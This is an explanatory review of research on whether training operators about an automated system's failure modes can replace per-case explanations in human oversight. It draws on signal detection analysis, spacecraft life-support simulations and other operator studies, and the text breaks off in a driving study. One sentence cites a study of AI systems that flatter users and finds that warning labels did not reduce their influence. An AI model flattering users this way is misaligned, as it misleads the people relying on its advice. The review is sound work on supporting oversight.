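# Does training on system failure modes substitute for explanations in supporting human oversight of automated systems?

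## What would it mean for failure training to replace explanations?

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The system is often a decision aid, which is software (with or without machine learning) that recommends a diagnosis, choice or action and leaves the decision to a person, the operator. For example, dermatologists get recommendations about skin lesions, and air traffic staff get them about flight routes. A decision aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. Reliability is rarely 100%, so the operator has to accept the good recommendations and reject the bad ones.

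Two common ways to help operators are failure-mode training and explanations. In failure-mode training, an organisation teaches operators, before they start, when and how their particular system goes wrong. With explanations, designers have the system show why it made each recommendation when it presents it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use the term transparency for how much a display shows of a system's reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Both training and explanations require money and attention, so it matters whether operators who have one still need the other.

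Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, people who oversee high-risk systems should understand what a system can and cannot do, and should also interpret its outputs correctly. Training seems the natural way to provide the first and explanations the second, but an organisation might hope to get both from a single measure. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat training and explanations as means to the same end, which they call epistemic access. An overseer has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation to see that there is a risk and what would avert it. They also warn that researchers have found inconsistent benefits from training and from extra information such as confidence scores.

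### Four outcomes of a recommendation

Suppose a thunderstorm closes the route of a flight from San Francisco to Denver. A traffic manager must choose among six other routes that differ in weather, congestion and delay, and software recommends one of them. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, built a simplified version of this job for the US Federal Aviation Administration, with a deliberately imperfect tool. The recommended route may not be the best one, and the traffic manager can take it or pick another.

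| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance (disuse) |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance (misuse) | Error caught |

Lee and See give examples of both failures in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Underreliance can be hard to overcome. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying …* reports that air traffic controllers rejected 25% of advisories that they believed came from a machine but were copies of their own earlier solutions.

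An operator who accepts a bad route may have deferred to the software, or might have made the same mistake unaided. To separate the two, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer first, then showed them the advice and let them answer again. They counted reliance only where the first answer had differed from the advice. Overreliance rates from such a study are not comparable with rates from one where people see the advice at the start.

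Overreliance is an outcome, and automation bias and complacency are two ways people get there. In automation bias, the operator relies on the system's output instead of seeking and weighing information. Complacency means checking less often than the system's reliability warrants, as when a traffic manager stops opening the table of alternative routes although the software is wrong on one flight in five. The resulting mistakes are either commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, or omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. An omission error could occur, for instance, when a storm cell moves across a route and nothing on the screen changes. The table above doesn't include omission errors because they involve no recommendation to accept or reject. For the same reason, an explanation attached to a recommendation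 cannot help with them, but training might.

An influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If that holds for every kind of training, failure-mode training can do little to replace explanations. As worded, though, the conclusion does not distinguish general warnings about automation from training on a particular tool's faults, and there is no reason to assume that the two work equally well.

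### Catching errors and merely trusting less

Suppose the rerouting software is right on 80 flights out of 100, and a traffic manager accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones (these figures are invented). Then either a supervisor circulates a notice that the software makes mistakes, which makes the traffic manager warier of everything it recommends, or a trainer teaches the traffic manager to recognise when the software fails.

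| | Accepts, of 80 right | Accepts, of 20 wrong | Correct decisions in 100 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 80 | 1.0 |
| Warier of everything | 55 (69%) | 6 (30%) | 69 | 1.0 |
| Better at telling | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 86 | 1.8 |

Overreliance halves in both cases, so the notice and the lesson would look equally good in a study that measured only overreliance. But the notice reduced the traffic manager's correct decisions by eleven, while the lesson increased them by six.

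The last column comes from signal detection theory, a statistical method for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for oversight because it separates two things that a plain error count mixes up. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the person's general readiness to accept them:

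d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right accepted) + z(share of wrong accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means that someone leans towards accepting recommendations, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting them. In the example, the notice moves c from about −0.8 to 0 and doesn't change d′.

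Something close to this happened in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which 400 people worked with advice from a language model. One task was to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In one condition the researchers removed the final number from the advice, so that people had to finish the calculation themselves. This made people follow the advice less often, but no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, they followed unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. Those rates give a d′ of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for ordinary advice. On law-school logic questions, a single sentence reminding people to verify the answer raised d′ from about 0.3 to 0.7. People followed wrong advice 44% of the time instead of 56%, and right advice 71% of the time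 instead of 66%. However, each person saw only two such questions, and the same sentence brought no reliable gain with the jars.

Explanations can shift a criterion too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who had no help. The criterion fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with explanatory information and uncertainty cues. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ detectably between the groups, but sensitivity here measured how well people judged the puzzle, not the advice.

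People can also accept too little AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to take either. Since the AI was right in most of the disagreements, a warning that made these people more sceptical would have made their decisions worse.

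How ready an operator ought to be depends on the error rate and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best threshold, which for the traffic manager comes to this:

threshold for rejecting = (chance that the recommendation is right ÷ chance that it is wrong) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

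If the software is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the threshold is 4, so the traffic manager should reject a route only on evidence at least four times as likely to appear with a bad recommendation as with a good one. If a bad route does four times as much harm as a needless change, the threshold drops to 1. A warning can therefore help where operators had trusted the software too much for the stakes. But a one-line notice might help as much, and a training course that only makes operators less trusting has not taught them to recognise a failure.

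### Before the job, or with each case

Failure-mode training comes before use and covers the system in general, while an explanation comes with a recommendation and covers only that case. A trainer might teach the traffic manager that the software does badly on westbound flights. When a westbound flight later appears on the screen, the traffic manager has to remember the lesson and notice that it applies. An explanation might show that the software chose a route for its light traffic, despite the weather. The traffic manager doesn't have to recall a lesson, but has to read the explanation and know enough about routing to see that the reason is a poor one. Workload, the demand that all of an operator's tasks and the time allowed for them place on the operator, can therefore affect the two differently. Reading an explanation takes time from other tasks, while recalling a simple rule takes only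 a moment, though the operator may fail to recall it.

Lee and See's terms help distinguish what failure training and explanations could each contribute. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust, and functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions or modes instead of the whole machine. Teaching people that the software fails on westbound flights is meant to improve resolution and specificity. That lesson cannot help them identify the occasional eastbound flight on which the software also fails, but an explanation might.

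In practice, failure training and explanations can overlap. Woroch and colleagues gave half of their participants three extra slides on which of two routing algorithms would do well on which flights. The slides included the reason, which was that staff of one airline had helped to develop the first algorithm around that airline's eastbound flights, and staff of another had helped to develop the second around its westbound flights. Participants also kept a printed card with the pattern on it. This was failure-mode training in its timing and subject, but it also explained how the tool arrives at its recommendations, and the card meant that participants didn't have to remember the pattern. If such a package produces a good result, we can't tell which part was responsible.

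Users can also need training to understand explanations. In another condition of Bo and colleagues' experiment, pink and red highlighting marked words that the language model had generated with low probability. To read the colours correctly, a user has to know that they reflect the model's uncertainty about a word, not about the claim it appears in. The researchers reminded participants of the colour code on every page but still suspected that more training would help people read it better.

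Outcome feedback, which tells people the correct answer after each case, complicates the question further because operators can use it to work out some of a system's failures for themselves. All participants in the rerouting experiment saw after each round how their choices and the tool's had scored, so the "untrained" half had some information about the tool's failures. The experimenters had made the failure pattern hard to guess for this reason.

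These overlaps could lead to quite different results. If the lesson and the explanation both convey that the software was built for eastbound traffic, whichever comes second is redundant. If the lesson teaches people how to read the explanation, each is more useful when people have both.

### A test with four groups

Two interventions are substitutes if each adds little once the other is in place, and complements if each adds more when the other is in place. To find out which, an experimenter needs four groups of operators: one with neither intervention, one with explanations only, one with training only, and one with both. Let Y be how well a group does, for example the percentage of wrong recommendations it catches. Explanations then have two effects, one among untrained operators and one among trained operators:

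E0 = Y(explanation only) − Y(neither)

E1 = Y(both) − Y(training only)

The difference, E1 − E0, is the interaction. Suppose operators with neither intervention catch 40% of wrong recommendations and operators with either one alone catch 60%. The interaction then depends on the catch rate of the fourth group, which receives both.

| Caught with both | E0 | E1 | Interaction | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
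| 62% | 20 points | 2 points | −18 points | Substitutes |
| 80% | 20 points | 20 points | 0 | Additive |
| 90% | 20 points | 30 points | +10 points | Complements |

In the first row, trained operators gain almost nothing from explanations. In the second, explanations help trained operators as much as untrained ones, and an organisation that dropped either training or explanations would lose the full 20 points.

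*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment on a different subject that shows the same arithmetic with real data. In it, 863 people answered questions with or without AI advice, and with or without something at stake. Stakes lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points among people without advice and raised it by 5.5 points among people with it, an interaction of about 6 points. The interaction is the same when calculated from the effect of advice, which lowered accuracy by 17 points without stakes and by 11 with them.

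Because the interaction is symmetric, it does not distinguish "training can replace explanations" from "explanations can replace training". If operators catch 40% of wrong recommendations with neither intervention, 50% with explanations, 70% with training and 71% with both, the interaction is −9 points whichever way one calculates it. Explanations add only 1 point for trained operators, so an organisation that trains its staff could drop them. Training adds 21 points for operators who already see explanations, so an organisation could not sensibly drop the training. Training can replace explanations only if Y(training only) is close to Y(both). The reverse requires Y(explanation only) to be close to Y(both).

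The choice of outcome Y also matters. If Y measures only how many errors operators catch, two interventions that only make operators warier could look like perfect substitutes, because once one has made operators distrust everything, the other can add little. The experimenter therefore has to measure how often operators accept correct recommendations as well, or use d′.

### False signs of substitution

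If trained operators already catch 95% of the errors, explanations can add five percentage points at most, and the result will look like substitution however useful the explanations are. In the side tasks of Woroch and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was above 90%, and in some conditions every participant scored 100%. That left no variation to analyse, so the researchers had to use response times instead. Researchers can address this problem by using harder cases or a scale that stretches differences near the top, such as the z conversion. If operators detect 70% of errors with neither intervention, 90% with either alone and 98% with both, explanations add 20 percentage points without training and 8 with it, which suggests partial substitution. After the z conversion, explanations add 0.76 without training and 0.77 with it, which no longer suggests substitution.

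Training can replace explanations only if explanations help untrained operators. Suppose explanations don't help but training does, so that the rates are 40% with neither, 40% with explanations, 60% with training and 60% with both. An experimenter who tested only trained operators would find that E1 is zero and might conclude that training had made explanations unnecessary. Testing untrained operators would have shown that E0 is also zero, so explanations never helped. Some real interventions look effective but aren't. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels about an AI system's habit of flattering its users changed what people thought of the system but did not make them less susceptible to its advice.

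Probably the most common mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In one condition of the rerouting experiment, the trained and untrained groups, with eight people each, "performed similarly" (p = 0.703). With groups that small, the result is compatible with a true gap of a whole standard deviation, which most researchers would call large. Berger and colleagues handled this problem better when they compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments. They treated differences within plus or minus one percentage point as equal in practice, then calculated the probability that one method beat the other by more than that. The same band can be used to test whether two methods are equal in practice, which would require most of the probability to lie inside it.

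Interactions are especially hard to estimate with precision, since the error in all four groups adds up. For the substitutes in the worked example, with 100 operators in each group who each judge one wrong recommendation, the interaction is −18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −37 to +1. An experiment with 400 people could therefore miss almost complete substitution. Nor could it show that substitution is almost complete, because the interval for E1, the two points that explanations add for trained operators, runs from about −12 to +16. Narrowing that to five points either way would require about 730 operators in each of the two trained groups, or fewer people who each judge many cases.

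## Do operators use a system better after being told about, or shown, its failures?

Failure-mode training can substitute for explanations only if the training itself helps operators. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested one version, in which people see the system fail early on. They ran several experiments on process control, which means supervising a plant that mostly runs itself. The plant was the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft.

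The simulation keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm lights up, and an automated aid diagnoses the cause. The operator has to choose a repair order, but can first check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the log of clicks shows what each operator looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to check. Meanwhile, the operator also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that pops up at random. The alarm stays on after a wrong repair order, so operators find out about the aid's mistakes even when they have followed them.

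### Warning people and letting them see a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports an early experiment with 24 participants. Some received a few wrong diagnoses from the diagnostic aid during practice, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the cabin's readings any more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

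It is less clear whether they also made fewer commission errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that five participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were the same size, only a split of five to none would have been statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence about checking but very weak evidence about commission errors.

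Manzey's team then ran two larger experiments. In one, 56 engineering students spent a first session learning to find faults by hand, and all passed a test on it. Fourteen of them then worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of an aid. The first version only named the fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third also carried out those steps once the operator confirmed. The experimenters told these 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then misdiagnosed one.

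Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, with no reliable difference between the three versions. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 found the true cause of the same fault. Most of the 18 would probably have found it too if the aid had given no diagnosis. People clearly still make many errors after a warning, but it is unknown whether this warning prevented any, because everyone with an aid received it.

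In the other experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the most automated version of the aid and the same warning. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. In both halves, the aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before making a final wrong diagnosis, which served as the test. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

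| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Warning and one early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut commission errors from 20% to 5%. This estimate is rough because it rests on eleven errors in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 2.5 to 29 percentage points. The researchers' chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives 0.049.

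Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already presented this experiment at a conference in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*. Both papers report the same 88 students, four groups and error counts, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The share of warned operators who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies widely between the Berlin experiments, from 20% to 75% according to Reichenbach and colleagues. We would therefore learn very little from comparing a warned group from one experiment with an experienced group from another.

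Experience had an even larger effect when the failure was a missing alarm. In a study of 23 students by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of those who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid failed to announce, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missing alarms during practice. For the second unannounced fault, the rates were 22% and 18%, presumably because everyone had by then seen the aid miss one.

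### Why one failure outweighs many successes

Half of the 88 students worked with the aid for two hours and rated their trust in it on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among those who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among those whose session began with a failure, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses, and it took about 20 to make up for the failure.

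This reaction may be reasonable, because a failure of a reliable system is more informative than a success. Suppose an operator is unsure whether the aid is right 99% or 90% of the time. A right diagnosis is only 1.1 times as likely from the better aid (0.99 ÷ 0.90), while a wrong one is ten times as likely from the worse aid (0.10 ÷ 0.01). It takes 24 right diagnoses to offset one wrong one, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is about ten. If the operator is instead unsure whether the aid is right 95% or 80% of the time, eight right diagnoses are enough. The less reliable people expect a system to be, the less another failure should lower their trust. In the Berlin experiment, trust did drop less after the second failure than after the first.

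Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops between trust and checking. Each correct diagnosis raises operators' trust, so they check a little less, and when nothing bad follows, they check even less. A failure starts a loop in the opposite direction, with a much stronger effect.

Participants' behaviour supports the part of this account that says failure has a lasting effect, but gives little support to the idea that people grow steadily more careless. When the aid was right, participants who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. This gap lasted for the whole two hours, even though trust had largely recovered. But neither group checked detectably less as the successes added up, and people were no more likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis after 20 right ones than after five. The researchers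 acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years, whereas a laboratory study has to compress them into hours.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the person had checked and what those readings showed. Of the eleven people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it anyway. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar memory gaps.

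The earlier experiment with 56 students gave similar evidence. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, apparently because they noticed that something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent their usual time. Manzey and colleagues compare this failure with inattentional blindness, in which people don't see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

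Training that only made operators open more gauges would therefore have prevented at most 13 of the 29 commission errors in these two experiments. Operators also have to compare each reading with the one expected if the diagnosis is right.

The early failure may have reduced errors partly by making checking more complete. The gap in checking was only about five percentage points, compared with a fourfold difference in errors, but skipped checks add up over several readings. If a diagnosis takes three readings and an operator skips each one independently, opening 92% of them leaves something unchecked in 22% of cases, while opening 97.4% does so in only 8%. More attentive checking could account for the rest of the benefit, but the researchers did not break down the causes of the errors by group, so we don't know how much each contributed.

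### When knowing about failures raises reliance

Seeing a system fail can also make people worse at using it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, which is likely to make people rely on them too little.

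The results probably differ from those of the Berlin experiments because the two tasks give distrustful people different ways to check the aid. In the spacecraft task, they can open a few gauges that show whether the aid is right. In the soldier task, they can only look at the same slide again and rely on their own eyes, which may be less accurate than the aid. The same loss of trust can therefore lead to useful checking in one task and needless rejection of good advice in another.

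Dzindolet and colleagues also found that participants who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, which reversed the distrust. This information was about the aid in general, not its answer on a particular slide, so it was closer in content to failure-mode training than to an explanation. In the Berlin procedure, participants saw the aid fail but were not told why.

Knowing about a system's failures can raise reliance for good reasons. Someone who sees an unexplained error can't tell which of the system's other answers are suspect, and may trust all of them less. Suppose the rerouting software from the earlier example, which is right on 80 flights out of 100, is right on 65 of 70 eastbound flights and 15 of 30 westbound ones (these figures are invented). A traffic manager who knows only the overall record should give each recommendation an 80% chance of being right,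 while one who knows the pattern should give the eastbound ones 93% and the westbound ones 50%. Learning about the failures should therefore make the manager rely more on the software for the 70 eastbound flights and less for the 30 westbound ones. A researcher who measured only average reliance could easily see an increase and wrongly conclude that the lesson had backfired.

However, Dzindolet and colleagues report that reliance increased even when it was unwarranted. Knowing why an aid makes errors can make them seem excusable without helping people spot them. For example, if people are told that shadows cause an aid's errors but don't then look for shadows, they trust the aid more without getting better at catching its mistakes. In signal detection terms, their criterion has changed but their sensitivity hasn't. This improves their decisions if they had been rejecting a reliable aid too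 often, but worsens them if the aid is unreliable.

### Three things that failure training might change

Training on system failures could work by making operators expect the system to be less reliable, by changing their checking habits, or by teaching them which cases to check. Each of these would lead operators to behave differently.

| What changes | Reliance on right recommendations | Checking | Duration |
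|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability | Falls along with reliance on wrong ones | Rises in all cases | Fades as successes add up |
| Checking habit | Stays about the same if checks are conclusive | Rises in all cases | Can outlast the loss of trust |
| Knowledge of which cases fail | Stays the same or rises | Rises in risky cases and may fall elsewhere | Lasts while operators remember the pattern |

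To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to ask operators at several points how reliable they think the system is. The experimenter would also need to record operators' checks separately for risky and safe cases, and count the correct recommendations they reject. Asking operators what they saw, as in Berlin, would show whether they were checking attentively or just clicking.

A changed habit best explains the Berlin results, because the extra checking outlasted most of the loss of trust. If operators had checked more only because they expected the system to be less reliable, their checking should have declined as trust returned. This argument is weakened by the fact that both groups opened over 90% of the necessary readings throughout, which left little room for checking to rise or fall, and that a ten-point trust rating only loosely measures the reliability someone expects. A better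 test would convince half of the operators after the failure that a technician had found and repaired the cause. The reliability they expect should then recover at once, so any extra checking that remained would be habit.

Knowing which cases to check can hardly explain the Berlin results, since one wrong diagnosis gave participants little basis for predicting the next. The lesson about westbound flights is meant to give operators that knowledge. Failure training would be most valuable if it did so, because an operator who checks everything gives up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Manzey and colleagues also found that checking became less complete as it took more work. In the experiment with 56 students, participants did 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to confirm a diagnosis.

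It is also uncertain whether the early failure raised sensitivity, because the researchers did not report how often the 88 students rejected right diagnoses, which is needed to calculate d′. A large rise in needless rejections seems unlikely. In the experiment with 56 students, people with an aid made the correct repair about 100% of the time when the aid was right, and anyone who checked the gauges could normally have confirmed a right diagnosis. The early failure also made no detectable difference to how long the 88 students took to decide.

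### Does experience beat description?

In the Berlin simulation, warning operators and letting them experience a failure worked better than a warning alone. The evidence is fairly good for checking, which increased in more than one experiment, and for noticing missing alarms. It is weaker for commission errors, where the result depends on a difference of seven people. All of the evidence comes from one laboratory and one simulated spacecraft.

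This does not yet show that experience beats description, because the warning was only a general one that the aid was not perfect and operators should check it. It included no example of a wrong diagnosis and did not describe how one would look on the gauges. Participants who saw the aid fail got that information as well as the experience, and a trainer could have given them much of it in words. Separating the two would require describing a failure to one group in as much detail as another group gets from experiencing it. If a detailed description reduced commission errors to 10% and experience reduced them to 5%, an experiment with one test failure per person would need roughly 350 to 450 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

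*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training cannot prevent automation bias. Two years later, Manzey, who co-wrote that review, and his colleagues suggested using practical experience of failures in operator training. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 people who had seen an early failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis. But the review's claim fits the evidence on general warnings much better than the evidence on first-hand failures.

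The 88 students took the final test at most about two hours after the early failure, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last the months that operators of a reliable plant may wait for the next failure.

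## Does failure training help with failures it did not cover?

In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, the early failure and the final one were of the same kind, since the aid named the wrong fault both times. But trainers can teach only the failures that somebody has already found, and a real system may start to fail in other ways after a software update, a sensor fault or a change in the cases it handles. Psychologists call it transfer when training helps in situations it did not cover. If failure training doesn't transfer, operators need some other protection against the failures it left out. Explanations might provide it, because they come with every case and don't require anyone to predict the fault.

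### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The aid in the simulated spacecraft can fail in either of its two functions, by raising no alarm or by giving a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues tested whether experience of one failure helps with the other.

Their 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, first learned to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session, all of them heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it, and then practised on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. The experimenter went through these students' fault records with them every 20 minutes so that nobody could overlook the misses. The other half saw the aid handle all ten faults correctly.

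The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, of which the aid missed two and misdiagnosed the last. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the plant more closely while the aid was silent. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students (74%), split almost evenly between the groups, followed the wrong diagnosis.

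Checking diagnoses would have protected the students who followed the wrong one. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the readings needed to check the diagnoses of the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. How closely students watched the plant when no alarm was active made no detectable difference to whether they caught the wrong diagnosis.

The earlier experiment, which exposed people to wrong diagnoses during practice, found the opposite pattern. They checked diagnoses more closely but did not monitor the plant more closely when no alarm sounded. Together, the two experiments are the best evidence that the benefit is specific to the kind of failure practised, but neither is convincing alone. An even split among 23 people is compatible with a true difference in commission errors of roughly 35 percentage points in either direction. Bahner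 and colleagues also analysed checking and monitoring separately, and did not test whether experience changed one more than the other.

Still, a sensible learner would have behaved in much the same way. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a function is, and sees it work in s cases out of n, can estimate the chance that it will work next time as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. Applied to the ten practice faults, it gives:

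| Practice | Chance of an alarm at the next fault | Chance that the next diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed alarms | 9/12 = 75% | 9/10 = 90% |
| No failures | 11/12 = 92% | 11/12 = 92% |

If a system's alarm and its diagnoses fail independently, two missed alarms are strong evidence that the alarm is unreliable but almost no evidence about the diagnoses. If one bad sensor could cause both failures, a missed alarm is also a good reason to doubt the next diagnosis. How far training should transfer therefore depends on whether the failures share a cause, which operators can't know unless someone tells them.

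Bahner and colleagues see this separation as desirable because it is an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. An operator who lost faith in good diagnoses because of a bad alarm would also be making a mistake. But the separation may not hold everywhere. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spreads from one function of a system to others.

### A test one week later

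All of this happened within a single session. Another experiment, with 45 participants and a simulated process plant, tested people a week after training. Participants trained for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an automatic system for repairing faults. One version was fully reliable, one detected every fault but misdiagnosed some, and one failed to detect some faults. In the test, everyone worked for three hours with a system that sometimes missed faults and sometimes misdiagnosed them.

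People who had trained with the version that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. This is probably because every fault report they saw in training had been correct, so they learned to trust the system's reports even though they knew it could miss faults. Training on one failure might therefore make operators more vulnerable to another, although the same result could arise if the training gave no protection.

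Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did, possibly because operators stop searching once they have a diagnosis, whereas a missed fault leaves them with an unexplained drift in the pressure reading. If training time is short and both failures are equally serious, wrong diagnoses therefore deserve more of it.

The three versions left people with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session, presumably because everyone saw the same failures. Trust ratings from the end of a course are therefore a poor guide to how much operators will trust the system after a few hours of using it.

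### Adapting to failure in the wrong way

Operators who notice that something has gone wrong still have to respond correctly. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005), 181 psychology students each ran a simulated juice factory. At each step, they chose to add between zero and seven gallons from each of two tanks to a mixing tank. They aimed to make 150 gallons without overheating the mixing tank. Two displays showed the temperatures, one with colours from blue to red and the other with gauges.

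Each student practised with only one display. The experimenters then told students that the other display showed the same information and that they should switch to it if they had trouble. Halfway through each of three rounds, one display began to show the liquid in both supply tanks as cool, whatever its real temperature. The table gives the share of students who completed each round.

| Practised with | Display that failed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
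|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |

The correct temperatures were on the same screen throughout, and students knew after each round that they had failed. In a second experiment, with 36 students, decision times did not rise after the display failed, so there was no sign that students stopped to think about the failure. Those whose practised colours failed changed their decision rule instead, adding about one gallon less at a time in the second round and about one gallon less again in the third. This only delayed the overheating, because they still mistook hot liquid for cool.

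These students had trained only in normal operation. *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2006) describes a follow-up closer to failure training, in which students practised troubleshooting a faulty version of the factory by working out which display was wrong. This improved their performance in general but had little effect on whether they switched displays when one failed. The result is discouraging because the practice covered almost exactly the failure they later met. Perhaps it had little effect on switching because students knew during the exercise that there was a fault to find, whereas in the test they had to notice one while making juice.

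Noticing the failure was only part of the problem. In the next experiment, 102 students practised with the colours. When the colours failed, the program paused for one group, drew arrows between the two displays and warned of a possible mismatch. Students in this group slowed down at first, but only 32% to 38% completed each round, compared with 29% to 53% of those whose colours failed without a warning and at least 88% of those whose displays kept working. The warning did not indicate which display was wrong, and students had never practised acting on the gauges. Teaching people to recognise a failure may therefore achieve little unless they also practise working from another source of information.

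The juice factory study is only indirect evidence about decision aids, because a temperature display makes no recommendations. But an operator who doubts a recommendation faces a similar task, which is to stop relying on the usual source and consult a less familiar one.

### Drivers in situations their training left out

DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared situations that training had covered with situations it had not. Forty drivers used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a simulator while doing a distracting search task on a screen beside them. An attention monitor alerted them when they looked away from the road for too long. One group had first watched an eight-minute video about the limitations of these systems. Another had watched a video of similar length that stressed the driver's responsibility, and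 a third had watched no video. Both videos mentioned that the systems can have difficulty when another vehicle changes lanes ahead, but neither mentioned difficulty with very slow or suddenly braking vehicles. Each driver then encountered four events that the videos covered and four that they did not.

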